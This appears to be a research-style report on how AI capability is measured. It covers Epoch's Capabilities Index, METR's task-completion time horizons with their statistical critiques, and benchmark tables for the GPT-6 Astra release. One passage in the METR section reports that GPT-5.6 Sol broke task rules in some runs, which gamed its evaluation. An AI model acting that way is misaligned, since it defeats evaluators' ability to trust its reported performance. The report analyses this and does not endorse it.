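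A longer series gives a steadier estimate of the rate of improvement. Epoch fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 and found a rise of 14 points a year. Extended to mid-November 2026, when Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, the line reaches 168. The 90% prediction interval for a new record-holder at that time runs from about 165 to 174. That range covers about eight months of progress at the fitted rate, so one new flagship model is rarely enough to show that the pace has changed.

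### The change of pace in 2024

To look for an acceleration, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines, joined at one point, to the scores of record-setting models. They used software to find the joining point that gave the best fit. They counted a change as an acceleration if the second line was at least twice as steep as the first.

Ho and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data. When they built a doubling of the pace into the simulation, the method usually detected it within two or three months. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations in which the pace never changed. The false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise in the data and the length of the series. The researchers therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence must then confirm.

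On the real data, the best joining point was April 2024. The record rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, or roughly 8 and 16 index points. The later rate is 1.95 times the earlier one, just under their threshold. This is weak evidence of a speedup on its own, because the simulations produced so many false alarms. The evidence became stronger when Denain and Barry found a similar change on two other measures in their April 2026 report.

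Epoch's September 2026 analysis sorted the models by type instead of looking for a date. The top score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, the reasoning line was already nearly five points above the non-reasoning line, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. This initial jump fits Ord's account of reasoning as a gain that developers can make only once, but the steady rise over the next 21 months needs another explanation, such as growth in reinforcement learning.

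Reasoning models can't explain the whole change, though, because it dates to April 2024, five months before the first of them. Non-reasoning models also began to improve faster. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and nearly a year later Claude 3 Opus set a new record with only 126.5. Over the following year the non-reasoning record rose 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no improvement with a year of improvement nearly as fast as in the reasoning era.

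The flat year may partly reflect an error in GPT-4's score. Few of today's benchmarks suit a model that old, so the interval around its score is more than nine points wide. Epoch also rates the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at only 121.9. If the original model's true score were at the bottom of its interval, the record would have risen by about 6 points in the first year. Progress since 2024 would still be more than twice as fast, but the change would be less sudden, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for when it did.

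The change also shows how a forecast can fail. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the data available in September 2024, just before developers adopted a new method, because that was the worst time to make such a forecast. The line slightly underestimated the next year's models.

### Which benchmarks go in

Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Ho and colleagues concede that their selection probably leaned towards maths and reasoning, and that most benchmarks are less messy than real work. The formula treats each benchmark as one item, however many questions it contains. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count for about twice as much.

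A single score also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Adding coding tests to the index would therefore raise Claude's scores, and adding image tests would raise Gemini's. Such changes could easily reorder the top models, which are often a point or less apart. They would affect the 36-point rise since GPT-4 much less, because the formula predicts most benchmarks fairly well from the single capability score. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounts for about 81% of the variation on average.

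Some of the results come from developers, so Epoch also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. Developers can still train specifically for well-known benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the index may make them look closer to the frontier than they are. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the index in July 2026, a level OpenAI had passed in March. That lag of a little over four months is shorter than Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months for Chinese models generally, and training for benchmarks could account for part of the difference.

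The index also does not account for price or speed. According to AIgazine, Epoch changed its method in 2026 to use each model's best result across all settings. This gives each model one clear score, but the index could keep rising by 14 points a year even if, as Ord fears, each new record cost more per answer.

### Why old scores change

Epoch refits the whole index when it adds results, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. When Fable 5 took the record in June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September both scores had risen by more than a point, to 162.5 and 161.7, but the gap between them had barely changed.

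These shifts matter little as long as all the scores come from the same edition. Comparing GPT-5.5 Pro's June score with Fable 5's September score gives a gap of 2.5 points, about two months of progress at the current rate. Using September scores for both models gives a gap of 0.8 points, or three weeks.

### Lewis's objection to the units

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in his essay *General capability*. He argues that to say progress has sped up, we need a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale, since the step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C. Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability does. Benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but they can't reliably show by how much.

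The logistic curve sets the size of a unit on the ECI. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 50% to 73%. The results don't require a logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and Lewis points out that it fitted the data about as well.

He considers this a fairly minor problem, because the broad picture hardly depends on the curve. Replacing every score with the model's rank gives a very similar chart, with a correlation of about 0.97. He is more concerned that the formula assumes the same curve shape for every benchmark. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the results would determine only the order of the models, and the distances between them could be almost anything.

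The benchmarks change along with the models, because designers write tests that separate the current best systems. Lewis notes that the 2024 acceleration coincided with a wave of new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models were best at. If developers and test designers concentrated on the same skills, new models would outscore older ones by more on the new benchmarks than on a balanced set. The formula would count that larger gap as faster general progress.

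He found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Without the penalty on large values, the ratio was about two. He notes that this fits his explanation but doesn't establish it. The newer tests may separate models better, in which case the formula has handled them correctly. The older tests may also appear to have shallow slopes because most of the models Epoch has tested are too strong for them.

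The other measures that Epoch checked don't settle whether the acceleration is real. A subset of maths benchmarks also showed it, but only one of them dates from before 2024, so the subset could share the distortion. METR's time horizon also began growing faster, but Lewis suspects a similar flaw in how METR combined its tasks. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Lewis would expect that result if changes in the mix of tests had caused the index's acceleration, but one benchmark is a small sample.

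Epoch says the scale is linear and that a ten-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on it. It also says that other things people care about needn't rise in proportion to the index, and that the number of points gained per year is meaningful only in comparison with another period. These caveats rule out reading 14 points as an amount of economic change, but they don't answer Lewis's objection, because comparing two periods still requires the points to be equal in size.

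An earlier result makes it harder to believe that the index has equal units. In an appendix that Lewis quotes, Ho and colleagues estimated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many users had the opposite impression. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the change feel gradual, and that the data on older models were too sparse to trust. Lewis instead attributes the distances to the formula. Users' impressions are poor evidence too, but a scale with equal units should have some outside support, and the estimate conflicts with those impressions, which are the most obvious place to look for it.

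### Reading an acceleration on this scale

These objections limit the finding to Epoch's benchmarks and the logistic curve. With those, the record score has risen about twice as many points a year since 2024 as it did before. This doesn't show that AI systems are becoming useful twice as fast, or that the companies' research has doubled in speed.

The acceleration could disappear entirely if points on the index don't all represent the same amount of improvement. If each point above 135 represented 43% as much improvement as a point below it, the 14 points a year gained in the reasoning era would equal 6 of the older points, and progress would have been steady throughout. The scale could also hide an acceleration that is still going on. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the same models form a straight line on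 Epoch's chart and an exponential curve on METR's.

Comparisons of dates avoid this problem because they need only the order of the models. For example, o1 came out two months before GPT-4.5 and ranks above it regardless of how much capability a point represents. Kimi K3's lag behind OpenAI is measured in time, so stretching the scale wouldn't change it. Forecasters can use such comparisons to estimate how far one company is behind another or how long a lead lasts, but not whether the frontier is speeding up. The results still depend on which benchmarks Epoch includes.

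Lewis's explanation for 2024 would be easier to test with a fixed set of benchmarks that distinguishes among 2023 models and among 2026 models. If the best scores on that set began rising faster at the same time as the index did, a changing mix of tests couldn't be the cause. Lewis didn't refit the index on older or newer benchmarks alone because he thought the sparser data would probably hide any trend. A proper test would need new, wide-ranging benchmarks of the kind Zvi described.

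## METR's time horizon: measuring models by the length of task they finish

A point on Epoch's index has no meaning outside the index. METR, the non-profit that tested Opus 5.5 before its release, avoids this problem by measuring models in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The hour is a measure of the task's difficulty, and METR leaves the time the model works out of the calculation.

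METR has about 30 staff in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits but no money. Investors and AI researchers follow its time-horizon chart so closely that a new point can set off days of argument.

### Timing people and running models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. Most of the others come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. Seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. These examples show the range:

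| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program to convert data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Rewrite part of a trading simulator for graphics chips, aiming to make it 30 times faster | 8 hours |

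METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

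Leaving out failed attempts could distort the times, because people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the tasks longer than a minute. If slower workers were more likely to give up, the recorded times are shorter than a typical professional would need.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, using a harness that let it run commands and use other tools. A program scored the results. Some tasks give a continuous score, so for these METR set a pass mark close to what people achieved. On the eight-hour research problems, a model had to match the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

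### From success rates to hours

Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

- t is the human time for the task.
- h is the model's 50% horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function that Epoch also uses.

When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. The formula closely resembles Epoch's, but Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans. The software finds the values of h and β that best fit the successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty versions of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

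Claude Opus 4.5 shows how the curve works. On the original suite it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The logistic function gives 80% when its input is ln 4, or 1.39. The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter one, which is 3.42 doublings, so β is 1.39/3.42 = 0.405. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon. The input is therefore −0.405 × 0.73 = −0.30, and the probability of success is about 43%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

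| Human time | Success predicted for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and the horizon is one point on that curve. Based on this curve, Opus 4.5 would fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and complete more than a quarter of 24-hour ones.

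Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that 50% is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that the main weakness of these systems is reliability, which a chart drawn at 50% doesn't address. Horizons are indeed shorter at higher success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and they had too little data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence. (The two-minute row above comes from extending the formula, so it deserves little trust.) The growth rate depended much less on the success rate chosen. Up to early 2025, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

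Opus 4.5's two horizons differ by a factor of 10.7, which is above that range, so the two horizons don't always grow in proportion. For a company that has to rely on the model's work, the 27-minute horizon is more useful.

Models mostly solve a given task reliably or fail it reliably, so a 50% success rate also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. When one model attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That share would be about 60% if every attempt were an independent draw from METR's curve. Trying again therefore helps less than the curve suggests.

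### Why success falls with length

METR's post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that AI agents fail to string many steps together more often than they lack the skill for single steps. METR also read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight for GPT-4. The tasks o1 failed were harder, so the counts describe how the two models fail, not how often.

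*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation, that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its success rate would then be 50% at the 50% horizon h, 25% at 2h and 12.5% at 3h, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of h. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was less than a tenth of the 50% horizon, so one constant risk for all tasks doesn't fit.

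A risk of failure that stays constant during each task but differs between tasks could fit. Some one-hour tasks are easy for a model and others nearly impossible, and a mixture of the two produces a flatter curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows mathematically that such a mixture can produce any of METR's curves with a slope of 1 or less, when time is in natural logarithms. Opus 4.5's slope in those units is 0.58. The same curve could come from a risk that rises during each task, as it might if an agent lost track of its earlier work. METR can't rule this out by measuring the curve more precisely.

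Repeated runs can help test whether an agent's risk of making a fatal mistake stays constant during a task. If it does, two successful runs at a one-hour task are exactly as likely as one successful run at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours without a fatal mistake. If the risk rises during a task, the two short runs are more likely to succeed than the single long one. A researcher can plot the chance of success against task length, once for single runs and once for two runs both succeeding, and measure the distance between the curves along the time axis. If the distance is less than one doubling of task length, the risk can't have been constant or falling. A rising risk would make tasks of weeks or months harder to finish than a constant risk would, which matters for anyone extending the horizon to tasks that long.

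### The trend and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues plotted the 50% horizon of each leading model against its release date. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3. On the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR trusts this slope more than the horizon of any single model. If its sample of tasks is too easy, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope will stay the same. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would equal only 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years on the original trend.

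They also saw signs that the pace had changed. o3 was clearly above the long-run line, and the models of 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. METR has since revised the measure several times:

| Version | Date | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1 | March 2025 | 170 | 207 days since 2019 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | 228 | 196 days since 2019; 89 days since 2024 |
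| Correction to 1.1 | March 2026 | 228 | Recent horizons up to 20% shorter |
| Update with a new suite, TH2 | November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended | 3.6 months |

For version 1.1, METR (2026) added tasks and moved its tests to Inspect, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, leaving out some that were no longer available and some that had never been near the frontier. Most new estimates fell within the old intervals, so the early part of the chart changed little. The faster pace since 2024 comes mainly from newer models.

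The March correction fixed an error in the statistical model and changed individual horizons more than the trend. At one doubling every 89 days, horizons grow about 295-fold in two years. If the correction shortened the last horizon in that series by 20%, the growth would be 236-fold and the doubling time 93 days. The starting year affects the doubling time far more, since the same version gives 196 days for the trend from 2019 and 89 days for the trend from 2024.

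### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026 it had few of the latter left, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The top of the interval is 13 times the bottom, a gap of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress even at a doubling time of four months. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

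The original suite's seven eight-hour research problems show why the interval is so wide. A model that solves four of them succeeds 57% of the time, and one that solves five succeeds 71% of the time. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, that difference equals 1.55 doublings of the horizon, so one more success would almost triple the horizon if these tasks alone set it. The shorter tasks make the estimate more stable, but they can't show the task length at which a strong model begins to fail.

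In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tracker's task suite. Marcus pointed out that horizons at an 80% success rate were still well below that limit, and he was right that METR could have used them to compare models. But this would have worked only for a short time, because 80% horizons were growing too.

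GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem because it broke the rules of the task in some runs. METR got a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted those runs. Counting them as successes rather than failures lengthens the horizon. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. One reason to count the runs as failures is that a company that gave the model real work would reject a result obtained by breaking the rules. But the model may also have been able to finish the task properly, in which case counting the run as a failure would understate its ability.

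The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, so METR could only get the two higher figures by extending the curve past that length. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, and the data point is of little use in a trend line.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, the same for every system, whose steepness could vary. In a second model, they also gave each task its own difficulty, so that two tasks of the same length could differ.

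They then fitted each version to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the remaining fifth. Both of their models predicted better than METR's straight line on all 12 scores they used, though some differences were small.

The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A typical half-hour task in the suite was barely harder for AI than a typical two-minute one. So a model needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Lewis raised a similar problem about the units of Epoch's index. METR's scale has a meaning outside the test because it is measured in human time, but its doublings are not all equal steps in ability.

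This could have undermined the chart, because most of the growth from GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes to o1's of about 40 took place inside the flat stretch. But METR's straight line uses a model's results on tasks of every length, which largely protects it. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into time. After rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's published horizons. The chart is therefore a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. For the strongest systems, all three methods gave nearly the same curves, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

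The result matters more for the future, because nobody knows whether the relationship between task length and difficulty stays straight for tasks of several days or weeks. If it flattened again, a small gain in ability could raise the horizon from two days to two weeks. A steep stretch would make progress appear to stall. Human times are also less certain for long tasks, because it is expensive to pay several people to spend days on each one. Even in version 1.1, experts estimated the times for 29% of the tasks, either because METR had no usable timings or because too few people had succeeded.

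### How far the tasks resemble work

The most common objection to the time horizon is that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they are so contrived that the results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, so the goal has to be clear. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few limit the resources a worker can use, and few heavily penalize a single mistake. Lee adds that in a workplace the goal may change partway through, and people may disagree at the end about whether the work was any good.

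METR had tried to measure the effect of such differences. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves. The trend also held on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems from real open-source projects, though the doubling time there was only about 70 days, possibly because the human times used for the easier problems were too short.

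This is a fair reply to the claim that progress exists only on tidy tasks, but it doesn't show that the progress extends to real jobs, because even the messier half consisted of tasks that a program could score. Kwa and colleagues concede that the trend could be meaningfully slower on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

Time horizons on real work may differ from those on METR's tasks in level, in pace of growth, or in both. If horizons grow tenfold a year on METR's tasks and are always ten times shorter on real work, real work lags by one year. If horizons on real work grow only about 3.2-fold a year (half as fast on a logarithmic scale), the gap widens by another 3.2 times every year. METR's messiness test found a difference in level but not in pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from the companies' internal data that the gap is growing.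 The difference in level, at least, is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, five months after METR had credited Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

Part of such a gap may come from whose times METR uses as the human baseline. METR gave some problems from its own code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained that code. Models performed as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes might take a contractor between 100 minutes and six hours. A model that can do it has a horizon of hours on METR's chart but saves the maintainer only 20 minutes. METR times people who are skilled but new to the project, so its horizons are more useful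 for deciding whether to hire an outsider than whether to replace an experienced employee.

In some fields, the time a task takes humans may not be a usable measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to repeat the analysis on questions about videos, which found little relationship between human time and AI success. They also cite work by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A researcher can still compute a horizon in such a field, but two models with very different horizons might do almost equally well on tasks whose lengths fall between those horizons.

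### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published its largest revision of the time horizon measure on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new task suite, TH2, and a second capability measure, the MCI. It focuses on abilities that matter for AI research, which its full title describes as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended.

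METR's new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means time horizons grow roughly tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. The doubling time in version 1.1 was shorter, at 89 days, but the difference isn't good evidence of a slowdown because the two figures come from different tasks and the last horizons in the earlier series were the least certain.

The new figure depends more heavily on estimated task lengths. Suppose a model's horizon appears to have grown tenfold in a year, but METR has overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two. The true growth would be fivefold and the doubling time 5.2 months. Experts can easily misjudge a task's length by a factor of two when nobody has been timed doing it. Estimates that get worse as tasks get longer distort the growth rate, whereas an error that affected all tasks by the same factor would cancel out.

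METR also set tasks that no program could score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to judge. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks resemble a part of research that automatic tests miss, where a researcher has to recognise which ideas are worth pursuing long before any result can confirm the choice.

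Models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. METR rated the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is compatible with the staff's verdict on usefulness if a design can pass METR's bar and still not be worth running. However, a change in verbal ratings isn't enough to calculate a doubling time.

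Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that AI will spread slowly through the economy, welcomed the more creative tests. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, and he thinks researchers need to do much more before they fully understand it. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. One reason is that a researcher has to read every proposed evaluation, and two researchers may disagree about it, while a program can score thousands of coding runs overnight.

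The weaker results fit Ord's point that companies concentrate their training on tasks a program can check, which also make up most of the tasks METR uses to measure the horizon. One year of ratings on one kind of design task is too little to show how much of the skill carries over to work that needs judgement. If most of it does, progress on that work should follow the horizon after a delay, but if little does, the horizon could keep doubling every few months while models remain poor at choosing what to research.

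### Converting Epoch's points into horizons

METR doesn't measure every new model, and it has struggled to measure the strongest. Forecasters therefore sometimes estimate a horizon from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rule of thumb is that five ECI points double the 80% horizon:

growth in the horizon = 2^(gain in ECI points / 5)

At Epoch's fitted rate of 14 points a year, the 80% horizon would double 2.8 times a year. It would grow sevenfold in one year and about 49-fold in two, with a doubling time of 4.3 months. The answer changes a good deal if the rule is off by a single point:

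| ECI points per doubling | Growth in one year at 14 points | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11-fold | 3.4 months |
| 5 | 7-fold | 4.3 months |
| 6 | 5-fold | 5.1 months |

The 50% horizons that Lee lists allow a rough check of the rule of five. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon rose from 4 to 40 minutes and the index rose 16.5 points, or 5.0 points per doubling. From o1 to GPT-5, the horizon rose from 40 minutes to about three hours and the index rose 7.3 points, or only 3.4 per doubling. The average over the whole period was 4.3. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and Epoch's 14 points a year imply almost the same ratio, 4.2. The rule is therefore about right but may slightly understate how fast the horizon grows as the index rises, at least for 50% horizons.

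This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a program can score. They could rise together while AI performance on work that needs judgement lagged behind. Naam criticises the conversion from ECI scores to time horizons on these grounds, arguing that the projected horizons greatly overstate the length of the research tasks AI can complete inside a company.

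The rule is also imprecise for single models. Claude Fable 5 scored 12.5 points higher than GPT-5, which under the rule implies an 80% horizon 5.7 times as long. The 90% interval around Fable 5's score gives a range of 3.6 to 8.9 times, which doesn't include any error in the rule itself.

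## The GPT-6 Astra release: one model on the public benchmarks

Epoch's index and METR's horizons both start from results on individual tests, and readers usually first see such results in a table the developer publishes on release day. OpenAI's announcement of 3 September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a 40-row table that compares Astra with OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

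The selection below also includes results from outside evaluators. ARC Prize tested Astra on its own puzzles and published the scores the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Artificial Analysis (2026) reran many public tests, and Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* collected scores from other independent rankings. Figures are percentages, except for the Artificial Analysis index and LiveBench, which are in points.

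| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 97.6 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 73.2 | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 90.4 | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 62.7 | 7.8 | – | 30.2 | ARC Prize |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2 | – | 65.0 | 63.6 | OpenAI |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3 | 53.6 | – | 55.5 | OpenAI |
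| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 74.1 | 72.7 | 67.4 | 73.7 | OpenAI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 | 52.6 | OpenAI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 59.1 | 39.9 | 52.0 | 49.0 | Artificial Analysis |
| Artificial Analysis index, v4.1.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 63.1 | OpenAI |
| Artificial Analysis index, v4.3 | 53 | 47 | 53 | 51 | Artificial Analysis |
| LiveBench | 82.2 | – | 83.4 | – | Journal du Net |

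Astra led on most tests. Its clearest loss was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in many academic fields, where Fable 5.1 was almost eight points ahead. OpenAI published that result but gave no score for Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, where Astra scored 67. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives Fable 5.1 a score of 70 on that index.

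OpenAI and Artificial Analysis ranked the models in the same order on Terminal-Bench, but OpenAI reported a smaller lead for its own model. Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points in OpenAI's table and by 7.1 points in Artificial Analysis's. Artificial Analysis also ran Astra on the benchmark inside Codex, OpenAI's coding product, where it scored 56%. Astra's three scores differ by more than its lead in OpenAI's table.

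On Epoch's capabilities index, Astra set a new record of 167.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve every game, but the score also reflects how efficiently the player learns. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model that needs more actions than this loses points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on this measure.

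The record has risen quickly since ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026:

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness is software that gives every model the same plain interface. According to OpenAI's account from July, it discards the model's private reasoning after each action but keeps its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, it also drops the oldest messages. If a model works out on move 40 that a yellow tile opens a door, it has to work that out again on move 41 unless it made a note.

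The Provider Adapter harness turns on two features that OpenAI uses in its own products. The first keeps the model's private reasoning available on later moves. The second, compaction, summarises old parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. When OpenAI tried both with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

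ARC Prize ran Astra on unpublished games at six effort settings. The costs are for the whole test, to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
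| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. The adapter raised Astra's score from 35% to 97% even with effort set to none, when the model should have had little private reasoning to keep. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from keeping a usable record of the game. Higher effort also mostly cost less, presumably because better play finishes a game in fewer moves.

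OpenAI's release table lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, which both used the standard harness. A footnote describes Astra's different settings. TNW pointed out that the fair comparison with Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%, and admitted that its own launch story had left out the difference in settings. The increase from 7.8% to 62.7% is still eightfold in two months.

Astra may not be the only model that can score near 100%. The Strands Agents team, which makes an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the team's own harness. If that is right, both models can score near 100% with a good harness, even though their scores differ by more than 30 points with the standard one. The standard score is better for tracking trends or comparing companies. A developer deciding whether to build on Astra would learn more from the adapter score, since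 real products keep the model's reasoning. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them on its leaderboard.

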